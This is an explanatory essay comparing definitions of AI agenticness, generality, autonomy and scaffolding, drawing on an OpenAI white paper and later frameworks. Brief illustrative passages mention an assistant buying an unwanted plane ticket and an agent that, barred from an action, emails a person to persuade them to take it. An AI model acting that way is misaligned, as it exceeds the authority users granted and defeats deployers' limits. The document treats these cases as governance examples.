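# Is agenticness independent of generality and human-like appearance in AI systems?

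## What agenticness means, and three claims about what it is not

Agenticness is the degree to which an AI system can get complicated things done on its own. A program that answers a typed question and then stops has little agenticness, while one that is told to arrange a trip and then compares fares, books the flights and finds another route after a cancellation has much more. People commonly call something like the travel program an "AI agent", but computer scientists have used "agent" in so many ways since the 1970s that some researchers now prefer to speak of degrees of agenticness.

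Several later writers have borrowed the definition of agenticness in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published in December 2023. The paper discusses which precautions developers, businesses and users should take as AI systems act with less supervision. Anyone who follows its advice has to judge how agentic a given system is. The paper separates agenticness from three traits that are easy to see and so tempting to use as shortcuts: how many subjects the system can handle, whether it has a body, and whether it talks like a person.

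### The definition and its four components

"Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems" defines agenticness as the degree to which a system can "adaptably achieve complex goals in complex environments ...". It divides agenticness into four components and gives an example of each.

- Goal complexity is how hard the system's goal would be for a human to achieve, and also how wide a range of goals the system could achieve. Demands for reliability, speed or safety can form part of the goal. A system that correctly answers analytical questions about both programming and law has more goal complexity than a text classifier that can only sort passages into those two subjects.
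- Environmental complexity is how complicated the surroundings can be while the system still succeeds: whether they cross several domains, involve several parties, stretch over long periods or call for several external tools. A program that plays any board game expertly ranks above one that plays only chess.
- Adaptability is how well the system copes with new or unexpected circumstances. Human customer-service staff can deal with a request that nobody foresaw, and an automated service that follows fixed rules ranks below them for that reason.
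- Independent execution is how far the system can reliably reach its goals with little human intervention or supervision. A car with level 3 automation, which drives itself under certain circumstances, ranks above a traditional car that needs a driver at the controls throughout.

Agenticness is a continuum, with no threshold above which a system becomes an agent. In *Practices for Governing Agentic Systems*, a talk about the white paper, Shavit (2024) said that a system moves up this continuum as any one phrase of the definition fits it better.

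The white paper's definition also includes no rule for combining the four components, so it can't always settle which of two systems is more agentic. If one system matches another on three components and beats it on the fourth, it is more agentic. But suppose a warehouse robot runs for weeks without help, while a coding assistant handles far harder goals but needs a person to check its work every hour. Which of them is more agentic depends on how the components are weighted, and nobody has supplied those weights.

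### Three things agenticness is not

The claim about ability is that agenticness is "conceptually distinct" from a system's performance on a given task and from the generality of its capabilities. Performance is how well a system does on one task, whatever else it can do. Generality is the breadth of tasks and domains in which it reaches a given level. Shavit and colleagues have at least one case on their side in their own footnotes, where they count Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess and could do nothing else, among earlier agentic systems. Shavit's talk supplied a case of the opposite kind. Someone had built an agent on a language model, a system with very broad knowledge, and had given it the goal of optimising its own code. It decided to create a second agent and passed on the same instruction, the second agent created a third in the same way, and no work got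 done. (Language-model agents have come a long way since then, so the story illustrates the distinction and says little about present systems.)

The paper qualifies this claim by adding that improvements in performance and generality may "unlock" a system's ability to act as an agent in certain contexts.

They claim that agenticness is "not tied to physicality", so a system can be agentic without embodiment (a physical body with sensors and motors through which it acts). They add that many digital systems are more agentic than most robots. They still think a body matters, because the risks and opportunities of agenticness both grow where independent execution has physical consequences, as in a driverless car. On this view, a body affects what is at stake when the system acts, but not how agentic it is.

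The claim about human likeness, made in a footnote, is that agenticness does not imply or require human-like appearance or behaviour, though such features may make people more likely to see a system as agentic. The term "anthropomorphism" is often used for two different things. One is human-like design, which includes features of the system such as a face, a voice, a name or a chatty manner. The other is anthropomorphism proper, in which an observer credits the system with intentions or feelings. One result is perceived agency, the ability to plan, decide and act that people ascribe to a system whether or not it has that ability. Wissuchek and Zschech (2025) agree with the footnote in *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems*. They note that researchers have long applied the word "agent" to chatbots and other software that mimics people, and they call this use often metaphorical,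 since such systems "do not inherently possess agency".

Shavit and colleagues also distinguish agenticness from consciousness, moral patienthood (having interests that count morally) and self-motivation. They generally think of agentic systems as pursuing goals and working in environments that humans set. So a system with no motivation of its own can still rank very high in agenticness if it carries out difficult instructions well and with little help.

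### What "independent" could mean

Height and weight are independent in one sense and not in others. They are conceptually independent because we can explain what height is without mentioning weight, and a tall person can be light. They are not statistically independent, because taller people tend to weigh more. Whether they are causally independent, meaning that changing one does not change the other, depends on the direction. A child gets heavier by growing taller, but an adult does not grow taller by gaining weight.

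Two concepts can be distinct without being conceptually independent. Body mass index, which is weight divided by the square of height, is a different quantity from weight, but nobody can gain weight at a fixed height without raising it. Shavit and colleagues call agenticness and generality "conceptually distinct", which commits them only to this weaker kind of difference.

The claim about generality therefore needs only the conceptual sense of independence. The white paper's word "unlock" suggests a causal link, and if gains in generality often bring agency, we would expect to find the two together across real systems. Citing the white paper as evidence that a model's generality is no guide to its agency would attribute to it a claim it carefully avoids.

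The claim about bodies has two parts. The first, that a system without a body can satisfy the definition, is a conceptual point that one clear example would settle. The second, that many digital systems are more agentic than most robots, compares existing systems, so testing it requires scoring both groups. Neither part implies that agenticness is statistically independent of having a body. If most robots score low while software systems range across the whole scale, knowing that a system has a body helps predict how agentic it is likely to be.

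Human likeness is easy to separate from agenticness conceptually, since none of the four components mentions a face or a voice. It is harder to tell whether human-like design affects agenticness causally. The definition doesn't establish that a friendly voice would change only how users perceive a system. Users who see a system as more capable might give it more information or authority, and according to the footnote, human-like features have "other implications for responsible design and deployment".

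### What a system could do and what it may do

Authority of that kind is separate from ability. A system's capacity for autonomy is how much it could reliably do without human intervention if people allowed it to, and its granted autonomy is how much they do allow in a given product or deployment. The OpenAI definition uses the word "can", so it describes capacity, while much of the white paper's advice is about how much autonomy to grant.

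The paper gives the example of a user living outside Japan who asks an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The assistant buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. The business that deployed the assistant could have required the user's approval before any purchase, or the user could have declined to give it purchasing authority, without making the assistant any less able to buy tickets.

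Other writers have drawn the same distinction in different terms. Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, reports that Richard Whitt, writing for an advocacy group in 2024, paired "agenticity", a term he took from OpenAI's definition, with "agentiality", the degree to which a system is authorised to represent its user. The OECD's working paper *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (2026) includes a scale of granted autonomy, which PPC Land's *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is* describes as having four levels. At the lowest level, the system makes recommendations and only a human decides whether to act. At the second, the system acts once a human approves. At the third, it acts unless a human stops it, and at the highest, it acts with no human involvement. An owner could move the same system through all four levels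 by changing its settings.

The two quantities do affect each other. Some tasks are impossible without a generous grant of autonomy. *Agency in Humans and AI*, a working paper of August 2026, gives the example of a driverless taxi, which would be useless if the rider had to specify every action and which must avoid accidents without time to consult anyone. The paper adds that this autonomy reduces human control. A capable enough system may also get around the limits on its autonomy. Shavit and colleagues imagine an agent that is allowed to send emails but not to take some other action, so it emails a person and persuades them to take that action. And if a deployer removes a tool, the system as a whole can do less, even though the underlying model has not changed.

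One measure of capacity is the time horizon, the length of the tasks a model can complete at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled human needs. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The measure doesn't depend on how long the model takes or what its users permit it to do.

### How other definitions differ

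Six months before the white paper, Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, had also declined to draw a line between agents and everything else. They listed four characteristics that tend to increase a system's agency, particularly in combination:

- underspecification, or how far the system can reach a goal without concrete instructions for reaching it;
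- directness of impact, or how far its actions affect the world with no human in between;
- goal-directedness, or how far it acts as if its makers had designed or trained it to achieve a particular quantifiable objective;
- long-term planning, or how far it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predictions over a long horizon.

They use a literature review as an example. With a search engine, the user types the queries, follows the links, reads the papers and writes up the notes. A more agentic system would take the topic, search for papers and compile the review itself, and the user would neither need nor be able to say which papers mattered.

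The main difference from OpenAI's list is that Chan and colleagues give little weight to autonomy alone. They hold that many factory robots are highly autonomous but have no agency, because they work only within the factory and affect only the product they are making. On OpenAI's scale, such a robot would presumably score some points for independent execution and score lower on the other three components.

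Bent does set a threshold. A system must have a measurable effect on its environment, pursue goals through several planned steps, and keep and update some representation of the state of its environment. Simple chatbots and classifiers fail this test, however well they perform. Bent rates systems that pass as threshold, intermediate or advanced on each of five dimensions: environmental interaction, goal-directed behaviour, temporal coherence (the ability to use memory to operate consistently over time), learning and adaptation, and autonomy.

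Bent's scheme and OpenAI's definition could rank systems differently because of how they treat learning. OpenAI defines adaptability as coping with surprises as they come. Bent assigns much of that to autonomy and reserves "learning and adaptation" for improvement through experience. A system that handles every surprise well but learns nothing from them would do very well under OpenAI's definition and poorly on part of Bent's scheme.

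Bent also rates a few examples by judgement, as illustrations only. A standard robot vacuum cleaner reaches the intermediate level for temporal coherence and autonomy, but only the threshold level for environmental interaction and goals. A personal assistant built on a language model reaches the intermediate level on all four. This gives some support to the claim that software can outrank robots, though there are far more capable robots than a vacuum cleaner.

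*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a later compendium, keeps the five dimensions and gathers existing tests for each. For environmental interaction, it includes some measures suited to a moving body and others suited to software. A common navigation score divides the length of the shortest possible path by the length of the path taken, with the result capped at 1, and averages this over all runs, counting failures as zero. An index of tool use gives 1 point for the best use of a tool, subtracts 1 for misuse and 0.5 for ignoring a better tool, and divides the total by the number of opportunities. The compendium gives no way to convert between the two kinds of measure, so it does not by itself settle comparisons between robots and software.

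The OECD gives "agentic" another meaning. Its *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, a summary of the working paper, describes an AI agent as a single system that perceives and acts with some autonomy, while "agentic AI" generally means several co-ordinated agents that divide up a task and work on it over an extended period. A highly capable system working alone would be an agent but not agentic AI, whereas on OpenAI's scale it could rank above any number of co-ordinated but weak systems. Both OECD definitions allow for physical and virtual environments, so neither requires a body.

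Definitions of agency differ most on whose goals the system pursues. According to PPC Land, the OECD working paper uses "agency" only for a capacity that includes forming goals independently, which is close to what Shavit and colleagues set aside as self-motivation. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, argue that autonomy and goal-directedness are not enough to define agency. They require action that is grounded in the system's own beliefs and desires, that follows rationally from its model of the world, and that an observer can explain by tracing it to those internal states. They consider an action on someone else's behalf not fully autonomous. By that standard, an assistant is less of an agent if it pursues its user's goals rather than its own, a distinction that OpenAI's definition treats as irrelevant. OpenAI's choice seems more useful for governing products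 that people buy to delegate work, because a wrongly bought plane ticket does the same harm whether or not the assistant had goals of its own.

None of these definitions requires an agent to look human, so they give little reason to dispute that agenticness is independent of human-like appearance. Its independence from generality is more open to dispute, because OpenAI's own account of goal complexity includes the range of goals a system can achieve, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel make generality one of their four dimensions of AI agents, alongside autonomy, efficacy and goal complexity.

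## Is breadth of ability part of the definition of agency?

### Breadth inside OpenAI's definition

Shavit and colleagues call agenticness distinct from generality, yet a system with broader abilities scores higher on two of their four components. Goal complexity includes the range of goals a system could achieve. The program that plays any board game ranks above the chess program on environmental complexity because it succeeds in a far greater range of environments, which is close to saying that it ranks higher because it is more general.

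The paper's introduction also says that agentic systems differ from image generators and question-answering models partly because they can take a wide range of actions. When the paper contrasts GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, with fictional helpers such as HAL 9000, the shortcoming it mentions is that GPT-4 could complete only a limited range of real-world tasks.

The paper's example of goal complexity, in which a question-answering system ranks above a text classifier, has more to do with difficulty than breadth. Both systems cover programming and law, but answering a legal question is much harder than recognising one. The example would still work if the definition left out range, whereas the board-game example would not.

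One way to remove the tension is to read every component as a measure of depth. Goal complexity would then be the difficulty of the hardest goals a system can reliably achieve, and environmental complexity would be the complexity of the most demanding environment in which it succeeds. The chess program and the board-game program would rank equally, unless some other board game is more complex than chess. A system could become more general without becoming more agentic, so generality and agenticness would be conceptually independent. But this reading would require dropping both the phrase about the range of goals and the board-game example.

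Even then, adaptability would still require some breadth. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) points out that Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player if someone changed the rules of chess, while Deep Blue would be useless until humans reworked it. Chess with new rules could count as an unexpected circumstance, which would make Kasparov more adaptable, or as a new task, which would make him more general. The white paper gives no rule for distinguishing the two, and a system that copes with increasingly large surprises will eventually be doing different tasks.

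A single hard goal can also require several kinds of skill. An assistant that organises a conference has to negotiate with hotels, keep a budget and write invitations. Shavit and colleagues include spanning several domains among the things that make an environment complex. So on the depth-only reading, agenticness still depends on how many skills a system has, though not on how many separate goals it can pursue.

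The alternative is to accept breadth as one input among several. Agenticness would then depend on generality roughly as body mass index depends on weight, so a wider range of goals would raise it if nothing else got worse. A very broad system that needs a human to check each step could still rank below a narrow one that works alone for weeks. The paper's remark that generality may "unlock" agency would be an understatement, because some of the increase would follow directly from the definition.

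Suppose a firm extends a coding assistant so that it can also prepare tax returns, which are about as hard as its programming work and need about as much supervision. If breadth counts toward agency, the assistant has become more agentic. If only depth counts, it is exactly as agentic as before, and people can now use it for more purposes. The depth-only answer seems more natural here. Counting breadth fits the white paper better, though, because the paper claims only that agenticness and generality are distinct concepts, and counting breadth contradicts nothing in it. The depth-only definition would still suit a researcher who wants to find out whether broad ability leads to agency, because a definition that includes breadth answers part of that question in advance.

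### Where other frameworks put breadth

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, compared seven definitions of an AI agent from computer science, the oldest from a 1995 textbook. They treat autonomy, goal complexity, efficacy (the ability to perceive and affect an environment) and generality as "core constitutive properties" of agency. They find the first three in all seven definitions, but concede that generality is "not an explicit feature of each definition".

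Some of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's evidence for generality is weak. They quote Shavit and colleagues' remark that nobody has specified an agentic system's behaviour in advance, and treat this as a sign of high generality. But nobody specified the moves of DeepMind's AlphaGo in advance either, and it can only play the board game Go. They make a better argument from governance, that people need to know how general an agent is before they can forecast its impact. This is a good reason to record generality alongside agency, but a weaker reason to count it as part of agency.

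A narrow system can still be an agent in their scheme. They hold that something is not an agent if it has no goal or no way to affect an environment. The lowest level of their generality scale is only for systems that cannot perform a task in any domain, so a program that has mastered a single game ranks above it.

"Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) treats breadth and autonomy separately. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system at least as capable as a human at most tasks.) The paper classifies a system's capabilities by performance, from "emerging" (roughly the level of an unskilled human) to "superhuman", and by generality, either narrow or general. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, is superhuman but narrow, while the chatbots of 2023 were general but only emerging. A separate scale of autonomy runs from work done without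 AI, through AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator and expert, to AI as a fully autonomous agent.

That scale mostly describes granted autonomy. Morris and colleagues write that designers and users choose the level, which can be lower than the system could handle, and that people might build an AGI and choose not to deploy it autonomously. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) draws the same distinction with an example in which the user's role changes while the model, tools and environment stay fixed. Few people would deny that granted autonomy is conceptually independent of generality, since the owner of a very general system can always insist on approving each of its actions.

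Morris and colleagues describe their levels of autonomy as "correlated" with the levels of AGI. They think people are likely to adopt fully autonomous AI only once it outperforms at least 99% of skilled adults across most cognitive tasks.

The two scales also overlap. For Morris and colleagues, a general system must handle "metacognitive" tasks, such as learning new skills and recognising when to ask for help. They suspect that the three highest levels of autonomy work well only in systems with such abilities. People can leave a system alone for longer if it asks for help when it needs to, so part of what makes a system general would also count towards adaptability or independent execution on OpenAI's scale. Narrow systems can still be highly autonomous in their own field. Morris and colleagues would probably classify even a car that drives itself everywhere, with no human driver, as narrow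 AI.

*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) treats autonomy and generality as conceptually independent and scores them separately, but a system needs both to reach a higher level. Fixed automation, such as software that repeats a scripted office routine, scores at least 0.95 for autonomy on its scripts but remains at level 0. At higher levels, the minimum autonomy score rises from 0.6 to 0.75 to 0.90, and the minimum generality score rises from 0.3 to 0.5 to 0.90.

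*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used agents, requires breadth of ability for inclusion. A system must meet four criteria of agency: autonomy, goal complexity, environmental interaction and generality. Among other things, it must be able to reliably make at least three tool calls on its own and to change things on a computer as well as read them. To meet the generality criterion, it must handle underspecified instructions and adapt to new tasks, so a system with a single narrow function does not qualify.

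A further criterion, listed under practicality, excludes agents that serve only one field, such as legal analysis. Claude Code, which Anthropic advertises as a coding agent, is included because it can do general-purpose tasks by writing code, while GitHub Copilot is classed as a coding-only agent and excluded.

Staufer and colleagues exclude single-field products, such as legal agents, to concentrate on the agents with the broadest impact. They offer no definition of their own and don't claim that these products aren't agents. Still, the exclusion limits the Index as evidence about whether agenticness is independent of generality. A narrow but highly agentic system could not appear in it, so the absence of such systems is no evidence that they are rare.

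Lassiter and Bent treat generality as a component of learning and adaptation, one of their five dimensions of agenticness, rather than as a dimension of its own. Other components of learning and adaptation include planning and reliability.

### A formula for breadth

Most of these frameworks don't specify how to measure breadth. Morris and colleagues don't settle which tasks a test of generality should include, or what share of them a system must pass. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on their work, proposes a taxonomy of human cognitive abilities as a basis for such tests.

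The same system can be classified differently depending on the definition used. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) examined the claim that current generative systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Evidence from 2024 and 2025 supported the claim under only one of five families of definition, the one that measures task performance.

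Legg and Hutter do have an exact definition. Informally, they say that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula for this quantity, which they call universal intelligence, is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

The symbols have the following meanings.

- π is the agent. It is a rule that takes everything that has happened so far (observations, rewards and the agent's own actions) and gives the probability of each possible next action.
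- μ is an environment, a rule that takes the same history and gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment. Legg and Hutter consider only environments in which this total cannot exceed 1.
- E is the set of all such environments whose rules a computer could calculate.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
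- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment in the sum. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Υ(π), the result, is the agent's universal intelligence.

The weights are necessary because a plain average over infinitely many environments is impossible. Legg and Hutter justify their choice of weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence.

Suppose there were only two environments, a simple one of 3 bits and a complex one of 10 bits, with weights of 1/8 and 1/1,024. A specialist that collects the full reward in the complex environment and nothing in the simple one scores about 0.001. An agent that collects half the reward in the simple environment and nothing in the complex one scores 0.0625, which is 64 times as much.

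Breadth matters a great deal when the score covers the full set of environments. Legg and Hutter conclude that Deep Blue would score very low because it succeeds only at chess. A crude learning program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward would score higher, since it gains a little in a vast number of environments.

Universal intelligence therefore measures the breadth of ability of something that the formula already treats as an agent. Being an agent in Legg and Hutter's sense requires almost nothing and doesn't come in degrees. They illustrate their set-up with a game in which the player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land. One agent that does well with fair coins guesses "one" every time and is right in half the rounds. It satisfies the definition of π as fully as a human player does, and according to Legg and Hutter, so would an algorithm that prints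 the digits of the square root of *e*.

The formula also has no term for supervision. Legg and Hutter allow π to be a human pushing buttons on a keyboard, and by the same reasoning π could be a program together with a person who corrects its every action. Two systems could have the same universal intelligence even if one works alone and the other needs constant help, so in this respect universal intelligence is independent of agenticness.

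Legg and Hutter's informal definition and OpenAI's are both about achieving goals in environments, but Legg and Hutter want the environments to be varied, while Shavit and colleagues want them to be complex. Legg and Hutter's measure even gives complex environments less weight than simple ones. (A complex environment can still be easy. Legg and Hutter describe one with a rich structure that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does.) A system that improved only in very complex environments would become more agentic on OpenAI's definition but gain hardly any universal intelligence.

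*The Start Button Problem* (Calderonio, 2025) reviewed five definitions of general intelligence, including Legg and Hutter's, and concluded that they presuppose agency because they treat intelligence as something a system shows by acting. If so, generality would depend on agency, whereas OpenAI's definition makes agency depend on generality. But Legg and Hutter count anything that turns inputs into outputs as an agent, so their definition sets no minimum for how agentic a general system must be in OpenAI's sense.

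Two objections to the formula remain. First, nobody can compute K exactly, and Legg and Veness (2011) accept in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that this makes a practical test hard to build. Second, *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses judging intelligence by decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The second objection matters because the ranking of specialists and generalists depends on the weights. With equal weights in the two-environment example, the specialist would outscore the generalist by 1 to 0.5.

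### Four systems on four scales

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate four systems from 0 to 5 on each of their dimensions. Autonomy ranges from acting only as the user dictates to performing all tasks without oversight. Efficacy combines how much a system can change its environment with the kind of environment it acts in, and systems that act in physical environments score highest. Goal complexity ranges from having no goal to generating goals of its own, and level 4 covers goals that require balancing many subgoals. For generality, level 1 is a single task, level 2 a set of closely related tasks, level 3 several different domains, level 4 most domains of human cognitive work and level 5 all of them.

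| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo driverless car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The Waymo car can only drive, so it is narrower than ChatGPT-3.5, yet it scores two levels higher on both autonomy and efficacy and one level higher on goal complexity. Part of its lead on efficacy comes from how the scale treats physical environments, but its leads on autonomy and goal complexity do not. The car navigates traffic and balances safety, speed and comfort without a driver, whereas ChatGPT-3.5 needs a prompt and someone to check what it writes.

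ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model that can operate a web browser and other tools, have the same generality score. Claude scores one level higher on each of the other three properties, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel attribute to its tools and stronger reasoning. So those properties can differ while generality stays the same, at least on a scale this coarse.

The comparison between AlphaGo and ChatGPT-3.5 is mixed and depends on how we read the autonomy scale. Level 1 covers systems that automate a single task, and level 3 covers those that perform the majority of tasks independently. AlphaGo performs one task, so it can reach level 3 only if "tasks" means tasks within its own field. If the word meant tasks in general, AlphaGo would drop to level 1 and breadth would be part of the autonomy scale as well.

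ChatGPT-3.5's score for goal complexity is also debatable. Level 3 requires a system to break a complex goal into subgoals, but Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say ChatGPT-3.5 lacked the reasoning ability to do this for sufficiently complex goals. Moving it down to level 2 would widen the gap between it and the Waymo car.

Whether the Waymo car is more agentic than ChatGPT-3.5 depends on whether generality is part of agency. If it is not, the car is more agentic despite being less general, because it scores higher on all three remaining dimensions. If generality is a dimension of agency, as Kasirzadeh and Gabriel hold, the car scores higher on three dimensions and lower on one, and we can't say which system is more agentic overall without weighting the dimensions. Their table therefore supports the independence of agenticness from generality only if we reject their view that generality is part of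 agency.

The table can't show whether general systems tend to be more agentic, because Kasirzadeh and Gabriel chose the four systems as illustrations and rated them by judgement, and the two language models are long out of date. If the levels are treated as ordinary numbers, generality correlates at −0.43 with autonomy, 0.40 with efficacy and 0.64 with goal complexity. These figures mean very little with only four data points, and leaving out the Waymo car raises the correlation with efficacy to 0.87. But a single pair is enough to show that narrow ability and high autonomy can go together, regardless of how old the systems are.

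A more current case is Claude Code as of October 2026, set to run without asking for approval. The following scores are the author's own reading of the scales, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel might disagree.

- Autonomy is 4, because it can carry a long job through to a finished result within limits that the user sets. With a requirement to ask before important steps, it would be 3.
- Efficacy is 3, the same as for Claude 3.5 with tools, although the scale has no obvious place for software that alters live computer systems with no human in between.
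- Goal complexity is 4. Claude Code can divide a large job into subgoals and balance them, but people still supply the job.
- Generality is 4 if we accept that writing code, reading documents and searching the web let it work in most cognitive domains. Someone who demanded reliable mastery of each domain would say 3.

On these scores, Claude Code matches the Waymo car on autonomy and goal complexity but is two levels more general, so systems that differ widely in breadth can score the same on the other two properties. Claude Code also scores higher than Claude 3.5 on autonomy and generality, as we would expect if the two tend to rise together. But the models, tools and permissions all changed between those two systems, so the comparison can't show that greater generality produced the greater autonomy.

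### Which definitions allow independence

Under a given definition, agency is conceptually independent of generality if a system could take on many more kinds of task with no change in anything that counts as agency. The depth-only reading of OpenAI's definition meets this condition as far as separate goals are concerned. The autonomy scale in "Levels of AGI" also meets it. So do the four characteristics that Chan and colleagues listed, because a very narrow system could still make long-term plans and work from loose instructions.

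Greater breadth makes a system more agentic under OpenAI's definition as written, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's four dimensions, and Lassiter and Bent's five. The AI Agent Index requires some breadth for a system to qualify, but any breadth beyond that makes no difference. Breadth also makes no difference for Legg and Hutter's agents, because nothing can make them more or less of an agent.

If a definition of agency includes breadth, a broad system can still be less agentic than a narrow one that is far enough ahead on the other components. But the definition can't be used for a clean test of whether general ability brings agency. Broader systems would tend to score as more agentic even if their breadth had no effect on how well they plan, adapt or work alone, so a correlation between generality and agency scores would partly result from how agency is scored. Researchers who want to run that test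 need a measure of agency that excludes breadth, such as how long and how difficult a job a system can finish unsupervised within one kind of work.

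## The same model as a chatbot and as an agent

A language model's range of knowledge and skills stays the same after training, but how much it does without help also depends on the software and people around it. The same model can answer one question in a chat window or spend an hour repairing a program. Comparing these uses can show how much agenticness can vary while generality stays fixed.

### From predicting text to taking action

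On its own, a language model predicts how a text continues, one word or part of a word at a time. It can write an instruction to delete a file but cannot carry it out. A scaffold, which many engineers call a "harness", is the software that carries out such instructions and returns the results to the model. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) describes it as the software that turns single-step prediction into sustained work over many turns.

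Suppose a shop owner wants to fix a program that prints the wrong date on invoices. With a plain chatbot, the owner copies the code into the chat, pastes the suggested fix into the program, runs it and reports any error. With a scaffold, software does the copying, running and reporting.

1. The scaffold gives the model the owner's instruction, along with some standing instructions and a list of tools, such as one that opens files and one that runs programs.
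2. The model writes a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format, to open the file that handles dates.
3. The scaffold checks its permission settings. Depending on these, it carries out the request, blocks it or asks the owner.
4. The scaffold opens the file and adds the contents to the text that the model receives next. The model then writes a repair, asks to run the program and gets back an error message, which leads it to try a different repair.
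5. A long job produces more text than the model can take in at once. The scaffold therefore shortens the older material, or saves notes that the model can open later. This is the system's memory.
6. A stopping rule ends the loop. The model may give a final answer without calling another tool, the program may pass a required test, or the job may reach a limit on time or cost.

*Finding the Right Fit* (2026) sums up the loop as reasoning, calling a tool and reading the result. The feedback in the fourth step distinguishes the loop from a script written in advance. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) describes a scaffold as keeping the model fixed but choosing later queries based on earlier answers.

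Shavit and colleagues match a few of these additions to components of agenticness in a footnote. Reasoning in steps before answering helps with strategy, running code helps with independent execution, and browsing the web helps with adaptability. The same reasoning applies to the rest of the scaffold. The table gives only the main effect of each part, but some parts have several. For example, running code widens the range of environments the system can work in and lets it check its own work.

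| Part of the scaffold | Component it mainly raises | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Goal complexity | Standing advice to plan and divide up a job puts harder goals within reach |
| Tools | Environmental complexity | The system can succeed in files, websites and databases as well as in conversation |
| Results fed back | Adaptability | The model can respond to an error that nobody foresaw |
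| Memory | Environmental complexity | The job can run for longer and cover more material |
| Stopping rule | Independent execution | A required test keeps the work going until it passes, with no person checking |
| Permission settings | None | They determine how much of its ability the system may use |

Any of these parts can also be badly designed. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* reports that when the same model runs in different commercial scaffolds, its main failures vary with the scaffold's design rather than the model family. In some scaffolds it stops before testing its work, and in others it keeps repeating a command that has already failed. Scaffolds also change more often than models do. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) notes that a scaffold update can change the available tools or how the loop ends, so a product may behave quite differently even though the model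 is the same.

### Five roles for the user

Even when the model and its tools stay the same, designers can choose how much the user has to do. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and name each of their five levels after the user's role.

Their running example is an agent that can operate a computer, browse the web, run code and write documents. The user always asks for help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

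- At level 1, the user is an operator. The user plans the research, searches for reports and analyses the data. The agent suggests search terms, summarises a report when the user asks, and offers to complete lines of code.
- At level 2, the user is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan and the user edits it, then they divide the work. The agent might read the reports while the user forms hypotheses and analyses the data. The user can take over the agent's share at any time.
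- At level 3, the user is a consultant. The agent plans and does the work, but asks which areas of the literature to explore further and has the user look over its references. The user can comment, pause the work or request changes, but cannot take control.
- At level 4, the user is an approver. The agent contacts the user only when it can't continue alone, for instance when it needs a password, or when it is about to do something consequential. It picks a format for the report and asks for a yes or no, whereas a level 3 agent might ask what the user wants from the report.
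- At level 5, the user is an observer. The agent produces the whole report, works around any obstacles, and gives the user no means of involvement except a log to read and an emergency off-switch.

The model's knowledge of economics is no greater at level 5 than at level 1. Its report may even be worse at level 5, because small errors can build up over many steps when nobody corrects them. Feng and his co-authors therefore deny that more autonomy simply means a better agent.

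They also distinguish autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has little agency, but it has high autonomy if it processes thousands of sums in the background without supervision. An agent with many tools that keeps asking for feedback has more agency and less autonomy. Under OpenAI's definition, the calculator agent would do well on independent execution but poorly on the other three components, so an agent can rank high on the scale of user roles and still have very low agenticness.

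Feng, McDonald and Zhang propose a test for assigning levels. An agent first attempts tasks with no help. If its success rate falls below a chosen threshold, a person provides the kind of help that belongs to level 4, then level 3, and so on until the agent reaches the threshold. The least help the agent needs to reach it determines the agent's level.

This test seems to measure something other than the design choice in their definition. An agent that can't do the work alone would need help, but so would one that can but has instructions to wait for approval. The test would place both at a low level, although the second would move up as soon as its designer deleted the instruction. Testers could measure capacity for autonomy more cleanly by removing such instructions beforehand.

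### Rating capability and permission separately

Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Separating Capability from Permission* by giving each system two ratings. They work for the oil company ExxonMobil, which needed a way to decide how much its AI systems may do unsupervised.

Their capability scale runs from C1, a tool that returns a result when someone calls it, to C5, a system that could run a whole operation such as a supply chain. Their permission scale runs from A1, where people do the work and call on the system for single tasks, to A5, where people set policies and the system makes the decisions. A system's capability rating limits its permission level, so a C3 system can have permission up to A3. The company decides whether to allow less, depending on how risky the actions are and whether anyone could reverse them.

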